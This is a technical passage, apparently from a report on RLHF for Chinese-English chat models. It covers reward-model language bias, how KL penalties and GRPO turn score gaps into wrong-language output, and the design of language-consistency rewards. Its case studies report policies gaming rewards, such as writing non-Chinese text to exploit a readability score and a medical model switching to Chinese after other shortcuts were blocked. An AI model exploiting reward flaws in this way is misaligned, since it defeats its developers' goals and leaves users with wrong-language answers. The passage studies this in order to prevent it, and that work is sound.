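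The reward model could end up penalizing all Latin letters, including those in API, iPhone and code, which would push the policy towards clumsy Chinese substitutes. In some pairs, therefore, a reply that says "API" should beat one that spells out 应用程序编程接口 ("application programming interface"). When the user asks for 中英对照 (Chinese and English side by side), the bilingual reply should beat a purely Chinese one. The data also needs pairs in which an English reply with a stray Chinese word loses, for the same reason that the translation pairs need English questions.

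### Balancing which language wins

A dataset may already contain mixed-language pairs from ordinary voting. If the Chinese response wins most of them, the reward model can learn to favor Chinese. ChatGLM's length balancing suggests a remedy by analogy, though Hou and colleagues didn't apply it to language.

Applying the length method unchanged to language would make English replies win half of the mixed pairs with Chinese prompts, which would teach the reward model that an English answer is as good as a Chinese one. Replies in the right language should have a built-in advantage, unlike longer replies. Wins therefore have to be balanced between English and Chinese across all the prompts combined, while the right-language reply still wins within each group of prompts that call for the same language.

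Suppose the data has 1,000 mixed pairs that call for Chinese and 400 that call for English, and the right-language reply wins 90% of each. Chinese replies then win 940 of the 1,400 pairs, or 67%. If the team keeps only a random 400 of the pairs that call for Chinese, each language wins 400 of the remaining 800. Always choosing the Chinese reply is then right half the time, while choosing the reply in the requested language is right 90% of the time. The team should balance each kind of task separately. Otherwise, a surplus of Chinese wins in medical questions and of English wins in coding could cancel out in the total, and the reward model would still learn to prefer Chinese for medical questions and English for coding.

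Equal numbers are not enough if people treat the two languages differently. Suppose voters choose the right-language reply in 80% of pairs that call for Chinese and 95% of those that call for English, with content equal on average. The reward model then learns a preference for English of 0.78 and a mismatch term of −2.17. This may accurately reflect users who don't mind English, or it may come from annotators who are impressed by English, so the team should look at the pairs before deciding whether to correct the difference.

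Balancing also discards data, and there is limited evidence that it works even for length. When Wen and colleagues balanced their GPT-4o labels for length, accuracy on the two parts of their benchmark rose by 1.2 and 2.5 points. In the ChatGLM experiments, the 32B chat model's average reply grew from 306 to 380 tokens after PPO despite balancing, and the paper has no run without balancing for comparison.

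When preference pairs are built automatically from scored replies, a simpler check is to count how often each language appears among the winners and the losers. *CroCo* used this check on its multilingual data to make sure that the pairs hadn't become English winners against losers in other languages.

### Centring the scores

The reward model may still score conversations in one language higher overall after the training pairs are changed. Subtracting an offset for each language can correct this, but only for whole conversations. A team should estimate the offsets after retraining, using conversations in the right language.

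ChatGLM's squared penalty does some of this during training, although Hou and colleagues introduced it for stability and don't report its effect on language. In the earlier example, three reward models fit an English training pair equally well, with English language terms of −3, 0 and +3. The squared scores of the two replies add up to 5, 5 and 41, so the penalty rules out the last model. The penalty is smallest when the term is −1.5, which makes the scores +0.5 and −0.5. The Chinese term also settles at −1.5 for pairs of the same quality, which closes the gap between the languages. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of penalty.

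Centring has two limits. If the English replies in the training data really are better, centring hides the difference. Also, in single-language pairs the prompt and the reply are always in the same language, so the reward model may tie the correction to the language of the prompt rather than the reply. An English reply to a Chinese prompt could then still score too high, so centring can't replace the language pairs.

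### Retesting the reward model

The fixed-prompt test shows whether the repair worked, as long as none of its prompts were in the training data. It should cover every kind of request, because a repair can move the fault from one kind to another. These invented miss rates, in percent, show the pattern to look for:

| Pairs added in training | Chinese question | English question | Request for the other language |
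|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Chinese questions only | 3 | 48 | 50 |
| Chinese and English questions | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| All four kinds | 5 | 5 | 8 |

A team that tested only Chinese questions would choose the option in the second row, which has the lowest miss rate on those questions but would fail English users nearly half the time.

The team should also rerun the tests for stray English and for tradeoffs between quality and language, then check ordinary accuracy in each language by type of task. An average across tasks would have hidden the poor Chat accuracy of the English-trained reward models.

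Ordinary votes also need to be split by which kind of reply won, because overall agreement can hide a bias. In the data of Frick and colleagues, always picking the longer reply agreed with 60% of all votes but only 6% of those in which the shorter reply had won. Splitting the votes on mixed-language pairs by the winner's language, as for an LLM judge, can expose a language bias in the same way. On Chinese prompts, a reward model that has learned to favor Chinese will do well where people chose the Chinese reply and badly where they chose the English one.

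## How reinforcement learning turns a score gap into English or mixed-language replies

Even a repaired reward model will probably score some English replies to Chinese questions above equally good Chinese ones. The harm depends on the size of the reply-only gap, how often the policy already writes English, and how the training algorithm uses the scores.

### How much English the KL penalty allows

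Suppose the policy can answer a Chinese question in Chinese or in English, the two answers are equally good, and the English one scores Δ higher. Let p₀ be the share of English answers before training and p the share afterwards. Apart from a constant, the average reward minus the KL penalty is

J(p) = p·Δ − β·[p·log(p/p₀) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−p₀))]

The first term is the gain from answering in English. The bracket is the KL divergence, which grows as p moves away from p₀. At the best value of p, the slope is zero:

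Δ − β·[log(p/(1−p)) − log(p₀/(1−p₀))] = 0

Rearranging gives the odds of an English answer:

p/(1−p) = p₀/(1−p₀) · e^(Δ/β)

If the policy starts out answering in English 1% of the time, the odds of an English reply are 1 to 99. A score gap of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 multiplies those odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises them to 1.5 to 1. The best policy therefore answers in English 60% of the time.

A penalty on the whole reply permits such a large change because a reply's language is mostly settled in its first few words. Once those are in English, the starting model would usually continue in English too, so the remaining words add little to the penalty. A policy that always answered in English would incur a penalty of about β·log(1/0.01), or 0.46 points, and gain 0.5 points of reward.

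The table shows the best policy's share of English answers, starting from 1%, for several gaps and penalty weights:

| β | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 3.4% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row is a realistic setting. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* used a penalty weight of 0.001 in all its runs. When the penalty is this weak, the length of training and the size of each update limit the drift long before the penalty does.

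*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general form of this result for any number of possible outputs. It also shows that the best policy keeps some chance of producing every output the starting model could produce, and presents this as protection against collapse. The protection is weak for language, because a policy that answers in Chinese once in 3,000 replies still satisfies the theorem.

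The calculation assumes that English and Chinese scores differ only by a constant. If the policy's English replies also vary more in score, training makes English more likely even when the averages are equal, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring replies. Comparing only the averages would miss this effect. For example, with normally distributed scores, equal averages, a β of 0.1, and standard deviations of 0.30 for English and 0.25 for Chinese, the odds of an English reply rise about fourfold.

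### What GRPO does with one English reply

GRPO adds to the problem by rescaling the scores within each group of replies, which can give a small gap the same effect as a large one. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a Chinese question. Seven are in Chinese and score 1.0, and the English one scores 1.5. The mean is 1.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the English reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and each Chinese reply gets −0.38. If the English reply had scored only 1.05, the advantages would have been the same. In general, if k of n replies are in English and language is the only thing that affects the score, each English reply gets an advantage of √((n−k)/k), whatever the size of the gap.

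The size of the score gap matters again when the Chinese replies differ in quality. If the seven Chinese scores run from 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2, an English reply at 1.05 gets an advantage of only 0.12, while one at 1.5 gets 1.07.

A lower limit on the divisor can stop GRPO from magnifying small gaps. For *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages, and in one of their two training runs they never divided by less than 0.05. Their version of GRPO compares each reply with the average of the others. Without the limit, it would give the English reply in the group of eight an advantage of 2.83 for either gap. With the limit, the advantage drops to 1.0 for a gap of 0.05 and stays at 2.83 for a gap of 0.5. In their instruction-following task, the limit affected 39% of the groups whose scores were not all identical,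 so nearly constant scores are not rare.

The rescaling also weakens the KL penalty. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of GRPO that divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a β of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.02 would without the division.

### Subtracting a reference score leaves the gap

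Subtracting the score of a reference reply, as the ChatGLM team did, doesn't remove the gap between languages. If a Chinese reference scores 1.0, a new Chinese reply with the same score gets a reward of 0 and an English reply that scores 1.5 gets 0.5, so the gap is still 0.5.

The gap would disappear if the system compared English replies with an English reference and Chinese replies with a Chinese one. But this would remove both the preference for English and the mismatch penalty. An English answer to a Chinese question would get the same reward as a Chinese answer of the same quality, which is undesirable for a Chinese chat service.

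### If the policy never writes English

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only replies that the policy produces during training, so if the policy writes no English in response to Chinese prompts, even a very large score gap has no direct effect on those prompts. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that a reward developers deliberately add for reasoning in a particular language likewise works only if the initial model uses that language at least sometimes.

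Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the mathematics for a simplified policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. In their model, the push on behaviour i is

push = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

where w_i is how often the policy shows the behaviour, r_i is the behaviour's average reward and R̄ is the average over all behaviours. If w_i is zero, so is the push. If English starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes roughly ten times as long to become common. Rarity therefore buys time, but not safety in a long run.

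A small test can miss a rate of English replies that matters in training. If a team samples 3,000 replies to Chinese prompts and finds none in English, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 0.1%. Training on 100,000 such prompts with eight replies each produces 800,000 replies, of which up to 800 could be in English. The team should sample at the same temperature as in training, because at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, and a policy with a 1% chance of opening in English would show no English.

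### How mixed replies arise

The same formula applies to single words. Suppose a Chinese reply has 20 places where the policy might use an English word instead of a Chinese one, such as "performance" for 性能, and it chooses English 2% of the time at each one. About 33% of its replies then contain at least one English word. If each English word adds 0.1 to the score and β is 0.1, the odds of choosing English at each place rise by a factor of e, so the rate goes from 2% to 5.3% and the share of replies containing English doubles to 66%.

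The KL penalty restrains language mixing more than a complete switch to English. After a stray English word, the starting model would normally return to Chinese, so each further English word adds to the penalty. This may be why a score gap that favours English can produce fluent English answers before it produces heavy mixing.

Language mixing can also spread without a score gap. GRPO normally gives every word of a reply the same advantage, as *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* describes. If the best answer in a group happens to contain the English word "performance", training makes that word more likely along with the rest of the answer. Over many groups these chance effects should cancel out, unless the policy's better answers contain more English. This is quite possible in technical subjects, where the policy may have learned much of the material from English text.

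### What happened in translation

The following cases show that reinforcement learning can turn a scoring flaw into wrong-language output. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary Chinese chat, and none of them involves a Chinese-English chat model trained with a reward model learned from users' votes.

Ichihara and colleagues report the clearest numbers. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Chinese, using the sum of two automatic scores as the reward. BLEURT measures translation accuracy. TRank estimates how hard a text is to read in any of several languages and doesn't require the text to be Chinese. A higher TRank value means a harder text, so the researchers reversed its sign for training.

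With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO raised the readability reward by producing text that wasn't Chinese. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty, setting TRank to a very bad score of 10 whenever the language identifier langdetect labelled the output as non-Chinese. These are the shares of non-Chinese output, in percent:

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
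| Before training | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | 70.7 | 1.2 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Before training, the model failed to write Chinese in about one in seven cases, so training had plenty of wrong-language text to reinforce. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 33.2% of the time without the penalty and 71.5% of the time with it.

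In an example from the same study, a model trained with GRPO was asked for a Japanese translation but answered with a simple English paraphrase. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a real Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. The paraphrase's total was therefore 0.47 higher.

The accuracy score failed to prevent this partly because GRPO adds the scores together before rescaling them. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the score with the larger spread then dominates the advantage. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO rescales each score separately, which gives both a correlation of 0.71. TRank still rewards non-Chinese text under this method, but the accuracy score has enough weight to counteract this.

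Removing the division does not solve the problem, as the result for Dr. GRPO shows. A gap this large steers the policy even when the algorithm doesn't magnify it.

TRank is a readability formula learned from text and does not model human preferences. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to RLHF because it used reward models that predict how people would rate a translation. In one Chinese-to-English example, a correct English translation scored 2.84 and a German one scored 4.58. During training, the policy wrote eight candidate translations of each sentence and was fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. Wrong-language output was rare early in training but could surge in the later stages, while the reward kept rising.

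Wrong-language replies can stay rare for the first few rounds of training and then surge. Suppose each prompt gets eight candidates, one candidate in 10,000 starts out in the wrong language, such candidates always beat those in the right language, and fine-tuning reproduces the winners' languages exactly. The share of wrong-language replies then rises from 0.01% to 0.08%, 0.6%, 5%, 34% and 96% over five rounds. Someone who checked after two rounds would find fewer than one wrong-language reply in 100.

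He et al. fixed the problem by excluding candidates that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length. One model trained on Ukrainian, Czech and English had fallen from an average BLEURT of 59.4 to 41.4 during training, but reached 65.9 with the exclusions. Some of that recovery may come from the length rule. The damage was far from universal. When they trained a Llama 2 model on Chinese, German and English with the same reward model, English-to-Chinese quality was 70.1 without the exclusions and 69.3 with them. A reward model can therefore sometimes score a wrong-language output too high without ruining the policy.

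### A medical model that switched to Chinese

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, the policy, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that searched medical texts and answered questions, came to write 64.4% of its answers in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim in an answer. The switch to Chinese appeared after the researchers had blocked two other shortcuts, very short answers and skipping the search, and had limited the number of steps per question.

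According to the paper, Chinese answers avoided the checker's penalties at little cost in word overlap, which is surprising because the reference answers were in English. But the reward formula shows that overlap hardly mattered:

reward = base score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

The base score is weighted 58% on exact match, 25% on word overlap and 17% on length. Long answers almost never match exactly. A typical English answer with an overlap of 0.2 would have a base score of about 0.22, and a long enough Chinese answer with no overlap would still have 0.17. The checker score ranges from −1 to +1, so it can double the base score or reduce it to zero. The Chinese answer could easily end up with a higher total than the English one if the checker scored its claims higher.

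It is unknown whether the checker did so, because the paper doesn't report verdicts separately for Chinese and English answers. Scoring English answers and their Chinese translations with the same checker would show whether it did. Each setup also had only one training run, and the switch did not occur with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B.

The researchers stopped the switching by adding "Always respond in English" to the system prompt and restarting training. They did not change the checker or the reward formula. The most likely reason this worked is that the instruction made Chinese answers too rare for training to reinforce. If so, the reward was still flawed, and a prompt without the instruction might have exposed the flaw again.

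The paper also argues that a KL penalty can't prevent this failure, because it limits the size of the policy's steps rather than their direction. The experiments don't test this claim, since every run used the same KL weight of 0.001. At that weight, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the ideal odds by about 22,000. A stronger penalty might well have kept the policy in English, while limiting what it learned.

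### Rewarding one set of prompts can change the language of another

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which Chinese questions are far from safe even though the reward model scores them correctly and its faults are limited to other prompts, such as coding prompts.

The researchers put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions. They then fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model, to imitate two behaviours. In the first, the model reasons in English, answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions. In the second, it reasons in Chinese, answers B questions correctly and refuses A questions. After this stage, the model used each language a substantial part of the time on both kinds of question.

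Next, the researchers ran GRPO on B questions only. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and it never took the reasoning language into account. These are the results on 200 new questions of each kind, averaged over three runs:

| | Chinese reasoning, A | Correct, A | Chinese reasoning, B | Correct, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 40% | 55% | 42% | 38% |
| After GRPO on B only | 95% | 11% | 97% | 87% |

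Training made the model reason in Chinese on almost all A questions, although it had received no reward on them and reasoning in Chinese led it to refuse. The model had evidently learned to use Chinese more in general, not just on B questions.

The researchers designed the model so that language determined success, and they started with about 40% Chinese. Real chat models have no such strict link, and the experiment concerned the language of the reasoning, not the final reply. It therefore shows that the spillover is possible, but not how large it would be in practice.

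Raj and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training. When they trained a policy only on Indian-language data and rewarded Indian-language answers, it began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts too. In response, they made 9.9% of the training prompts English. This is a reason to test Chinese-English chat models on every kind of Chinese prompt after any stage of reinforcement learning, including a stage that used only English prompts.

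### Telling a reward gap from other causes

English replies may become more common during training because the reward model scores English higher than equally good Chinese. The reward model may also score both languages equally while the policy gives better answers in English, or training may have damaged the policy's ability to keep to one language. The rise in English replies alone doesn't prove which cause is responsible, and each needs a different fix.

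Rewards for correct final answers are the usual example of rewards that do not depend on language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a reward puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning, but it studies drift towards text that people find hard to read, not towards another language. The mixed-language reasoning that DeepSeek reported in its R1 models arose under rewards of this kind. According to *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), GRPO pulls reasoning towards the language that dominates a model's pretraining data. The effect was catastrophic for Thai and Ukrainian but minimal for Chinese, and harder questions made it worse.

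A reward that ignores language does not by itself explain a move to English. In the simplified model of Barzdukas and colleagues, if two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one that was more common at the start becomes even more common. On Chinese prompts, that would normally be answering in Chinese. A steady rise in English under such a reward therefore suggests that the English answers score higher on what the reward measures.

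A team can get a first indication of the score gap from its training logs. For each group of replies to the same prompt that contains both languages, it subtracts the average score of the Chinese replies from that of the English ones. Raj and colleagues did this with Latin and Indian scripts in a run whose reward had no language term, and found that answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more. Most of the difference came from tasks that involved structured data or office software, where English field names are normal. Because the replies can also differ in content, the comparison can't separate a preference for English from better English answers. It also works only while the policy still uses both languages.

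Separating the causes takes extra training runs from the same starting model, on the same prompts:

| Run | If the reward model prefers English | If the policy's English answers are better | If training damages language control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | English rises | English rises | Wrong-language text rises |
| Every reply scored in Chinese, with English ones translated first | No rise | English rises | Wrong-language text rises |
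| Scores shuffled at random among the replies to each prompt | No rise | No rise | Wrong-language text rises |

In the run with translation, the policy can still get a higher reward by writing in English if that produces a better answer, but the reward model scores only Chinese text. Awkward translation could lower the scores of English replies and hide a quality advantage. Translating the Chinese replies into English and back treats both languages similarly.

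Shuffling the scores within each group keeps their spread but breaks their connection with the replies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, included a similar control with random rewards, which matched the baseline on every measure. Random updates partly cancel each other, so a shuffled run may stay closer to the starting model than an ordinary run and do less damage. A team should compare the runs both at the same KL divergence from the starting model and after the same number of steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

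In the translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues used the same model and training method with and without the language penalty. Non-Chinese output was 1.2% with the penalty and 68.7% without it. The remaining explanation for this difference is the gap in the reward, since general damage from training can't account for it, and neither can better answers, because a text that isn't in Chinese is not a good Chinese translation.

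The cause of language switching is harder to diagnose in chat, because an English answer to a Chinese question may be more accurate, and because one cause can lead to another. In the first of Raj and colleagues' training runs, scores for finding answers in a passage fell by 19.3 points in Indian languages and rose by 11.7 in English. If training weakened a policy's Chinese in the same way, its English answers would be better by comparison, and even a reward model with no language bias would favour them. Adding preference pairs to remove a bias towards English wouldn't solve that problem. The policy would need better training in Chinese, or a reward that explicitly penalises replies in the wrong language.

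## Adding a language-consistency reward or check

A language-consistency reward scores the language of the output separately, so that staying in Chinese no longer depends entirely on what the reward model has learned. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − λ · w(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's score, w is 1 if a program classifies the reply as being in the wrong language and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. A team has to decide which text the program checks, how it measures language, and how large λ should be.

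### Which text to check

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they reply. Most published language rewards cover that reasoning, because developers designed them for training on maths and code. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, runs fastText separately on the reasoning and the rest of the output. The reasoning gets 60% of the weight because it makes up most of the text. If each part scores 1 in the right language and 0 in the wrong one, a model that reasons in German but replies in English gets 60% of the language reward.

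For chat, that weighting should be reversed, with most or all of the weight on the final reply, because the user mainly needs the reply to be in the right language. If the model doesn't write its reasoning separately, any working is part of the reply, so a check on the reply covers both.

The program also needs an expected language for each prompt. *Magistral* uses the language of the problem, which works for maths but not for translation requests. A chat team can apply its written language rule to every training prompt in advance and store the result with the prompt. Where the rule gives no clear answer, it is safest to leave the penalty off.

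### How to measure the language

Chinese and English use different scripts, so a program can tell their characters apart by Unicode range, the block of code numbers assigned to each script. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this kind of check to train a model in Tibetan. Their main reward compared the meaning of the output with that of a reference text, and it could score mixed-language output highly. They therefore added a second reward, which was 1 for output in a consistent language and 0 for mixed output.

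Recognising the characters is the easy part. The harder question is how much English a Chinese reply may contain, and different measures disagree sharply even on a single sentence. Take 这个方案的performance很好 ("This plan's performance is good"):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of characters that are Chinese | 7 of 18, or 39% |
| Share of words that are Chinese | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Does it contain any Latin letters? | Yes, so it fails |
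| Main language according to a classifier | Probably Chinese, so it passes |

Counting characters overstates the share of English in a response, because an English word has many letters and a Chinese word usually has one or two characters. Counting words is fairer, but Chinese has no spaces, so the program first has to split the text into words. A ban on Latin letters would also reject terms like "API" and "iPhone", which are normal in Chinese text. A language classifier allows those terms, but it also allows unnecessary English words like "performance".

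No single measure covers both faults, so a chat team is better off with two checks. A classifier can detect replies whose main language is wrong and apply the full penalty. A word count that excludes code, links, quotations and the team's accepted terms can detect stray English and apply a much smaller penalty.

### DeepSeek-R1: the share of words in the target language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, only with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and it sometimes combined English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to a base model trained on several languages, especially those two. For R1, they added a language reward:

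language reward = number of target-language words in the reasoning / number of words in the reasoning

The language-consistency reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so 950 out of 1,000 words gives a reward of 0.95. The researchers add it directly to the other rewards, on both reasoning tasks and general prompts.

For the general prompts, the part of this training closest to chat, the language reward counts only words in the reasoning, and the helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary. When the target language is Chinese, a policy can therefore reason in Chinese, answer in English, and still get the full language reward. Any penalty for the English answer has to come from the reward model.

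GRPO's rescaling can also give small differences in the share a very large effect. Suppose the policy writes 16 equally correct solutions, of which 15 are entirely in Chinese and one is 98% Chinese. The 98% solution gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it were entirely in English. On problems that the policy always solves, the language reward determines the whole update. Training discourages the few English words even if they were necessary technical terms.

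To test the reward, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model distilled from R1, with and without it. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward and held steady with it. Performance in maths was about the same in both runs, but coding was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

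### Magistral: a small bonus for a matching label

Mistral AI translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each solution, the reward program removes LaTeX (the code for formulas) and code blocks from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then runs a fastText classifier on each to identify its language. If all three are in the same language, the solution earns an extra 0.1. Proper formatting also earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 0.9, so language consistency makes up an eleventh of the maximum reward.

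Because the label depends on the main language, a few stray words will usually not lower the policy's reward. The bonus also has a milder effect on easy problems than R1's, because Mistral AI subtracts the group's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch. Suppose that one of 16 correct solutions misses the bonus. Its reward is 0.094 below the group's average, so if the batch has a standard deviation of 0.4, its advantage is only −0.23.

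*Magistral* reports that these changes were enough for the model to follow the user's language with little mixing while keeping its performance on reasoning tasks. The model could also reason in languages outside the six. The system prompt also included an instruction to write the thoughts and summary in the language of the task, so these results can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

### M-Thinker: rejection for any wrong language

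Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use a much stricter rule for their maths model M-Thinker. They run the langdetect library on the reasoning and on the answer. Each part passes only if the library finds exactly one language and it is the language of the question. The language reward is 0 if both parts pass and −1 otherwise. The total is then

−1 if the language or the format is wrong

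accuracy × (1 + alignment) otherwise

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Alignment, between 0 and 1, is an LLM judge's estimate of how well the intermediate results match those in the model's own English reasoning. In the right language, a correct answer therefore scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one scores 0. Even a correct answer scores −1 if it is in the wrong language, so any properly formatted answer in the right language ranks above every answer in the wrong one.

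A model can't learn from such a rule if every attempt fails. The smaller of the two starting models stayed in Japanese in only 0.7% of its responses to Japanese questions. With eight attempts per question, all eight would fail about 95% of the time. Each would then receive the same reward of −1, and so an advantage of zero. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 correct, single-language solutions. Chinese would have been an easier starting point, since the smaller model already stayed in Chinese on 63% of Chinese questions.

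M-Thinker's reported language consistency is nearly 100% after training. However, a strict rule depends on the accuracy of its detector, and *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker's training could produce reasoning that passed the check but still contained many Chinese and English words.

### Bonus, penalty or rejection

Under GRPO, adding 0.1 for the right language has the same effect as subtracting 0.1 for the wrong one. Every reply to a prompt scores 0.1 higher with the bonus than with the penalty, and subtracting the group's average removes that constant. The KL calculation gives the same result, because only the difference between two replies' rewards affects their relative odds.

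Rejection replaces the score, so the quality of an English reply no longer matters, whereas under a penalty an excellent English reply can still beat a poor Chinese one. *LANG* (2026), another method for multilingual reasoning, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all receive 0, so the group provides no training signal about language. M-Thinker's rule still provides one if the answers differ in language, because it gives 0 to a wrong answer in the right language and −1 to any answer in the wrong language.

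A team can also drop wrong-language replies from the batch before the update. This keeps the policy from learning to imitate them but doesn't push it away from them, because GRPO discourages a reply only if it stays in the group with a low score.

Two other designs use fixed penalties. *SRPO* (2025), a report on training in maths and coding, subtracts 0.1 for any language mixing, while a correct maths answer earns 1. *FEVO* deducts 0.5 for heavy mixing, which is fairly modest compared with its +2.0 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one.

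A fair way to compare all these designs is by how much accuracy the policy must gain from breaking the language rule before doing so raises its expected reward. For Magistral, the required gain is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percentage points. The rows for DeepSeek-R1 assume that a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Design | Cost of breaking the language rule | Correct answer minus wrong answer | Accuracy gain at which breaking it pays |
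|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 5% of words in another language | 0.05 | 1.0 | Above 5 points |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, all words in another language | 1.0 | 1.0 | Never |
| *SRPO* | 0.1 | 1.0 | Above 10 points |
| *Magistral* | 0.1 | 0.9 | Above 11 points |
| *FEVO* | 0.5 | 3.5 | Above 14 points |
| *LANG* | Reward becomes 0 | 1.0 | Never |
| *Think Natively* (M-Thinker) | Reward becomes −1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | Never |

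If a policy solves 50% of hard problems when it reasons in Chinese and 65% when it reasons in English, Magistral's bonus is too small to keep it reasoning in Chinese. Switching to English would add 0.135 in expected reward and lose the 0.1 bonus. A small bonus can work well when the policy is nearly as good in both languages, which is more likely for Chinese and English than for Thai and English.

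In the Tibetan study, the meaning reward can outweigh the script check, even though the study calls the check a hard constraint. The meaning reward has a weight of 1.5 and the language reward a weight of 1.0, so mixed output with a perfect meaning score gets 1.5, while clean output with a meaning score of 0.3 gets 1.45.

### The smallest penalty that removes the gain

Chat rewards have no fixed value for a correct answer, so a team has to size its penalty from the reward model's own scores. Let Δ be the reply-only gap, and let Q be the extra score that the policy's English replies earn because their content is better. By switching to English, the policy gains

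Δ + Q − λ

so the penalty removes the gain only if λ is greater than Δ + Q. In the question about antibiotics for a cold, the Chinese answer scored 2.0 and its English translation 2.5, which makes Δ 0.5. Suppose the policy also writes better medical answers in English, worth another 0.4. Its English answer then scores 2.9, and λ has to be above 0.9. A team that measured only the bias in the reward model would choose a penalty just above 0.5, and the policy would still drift into English.

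A penalty of exactly 0.9 removes the reward's bias towards either language, but it does not train the policy to write less English than it already does. Reducing English from 1% to 0.1% means cutting its odds by a factor of about ten. With a KL weight β of 0.1, that takes an extra 0.1 × log(10), or 0.23 points, which brings the penalty to 1.13.

Detectors also make mistakes. If the program catches a share c of English replies and wrongly flags a share f of Chinese ones, the average difference in penalty is only λ(c − f). The condition becomes

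λ > (Δ + Q) / (c − f)

With 95% of English replies caught and 2% of Chinese ones wrongly flagged, the minimum rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

The gap varies across prompts, so with a penalty based on the average, switching would still increase the reward on many of them. A better starting point is a penalty that exceeds Δ + Q on, say, 95% of a representative set of Chinese prompts. The team should measure Δ and Q again whenever it retrains the reward model, because the new model may use a different scale. It should also update Q during training, as the policy's Chinese and English may improve at different rates.

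### When the penalty is too large

The exact size of the penalty matters because real language detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a good answer, a huge penalty can make that answer score lower than a poor one.

Suppose a user asks 怎样在Excel里按部门汇总工资？ ("How do I total salaries by department in Excel?"). A good Chinese answer has to name the function SUMIF. A poor one tells the user to add up the salaries on a calculator. The team's detector is crude and flags any reply with Latin letters. These invented totals show what happens at three penalty sizes:

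| Reply | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, Chinese answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cold, English answer | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Excel, correct Chinese answer with "SUMIF" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Excel, poor Chinese answer without English | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A penalty of 0.5 is too small, because the English answer about colds still outscores the Chinese one. At 1.0, the Chinese answer wins, and so does the correct Excel answer. At 3.0, the calculator answer outscores the correct Excel answer by 1.8 points, and the policy learns to avoid naming the function.

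The usable penalty sizes here range from 0.9 to 1.2, where 1.2 is the quality difference between the two Excel answers. On other prompts, there might be no usable penalty size. An English answer to the Excel question would also be flagged, so it would keep its full lead over the correct Chinese answer at every penalty size. The solution is a detector that accepts function names.

Very large penalties cause another problem under GRPO, even when the detector is right. *Nemotron-Cascade* scores a mixed-language reply to an English prompt 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. Because the reward model's scores have no fixed limits, setting the penalty relative to the lowest score guarantees that a mixed reply comes last.

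Suppose a group has seven clean replies that score from 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2, and one mixed reply. If the lowest score in the batch is −3, the mixed reply gets −13. These are the resulting advantages when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation:

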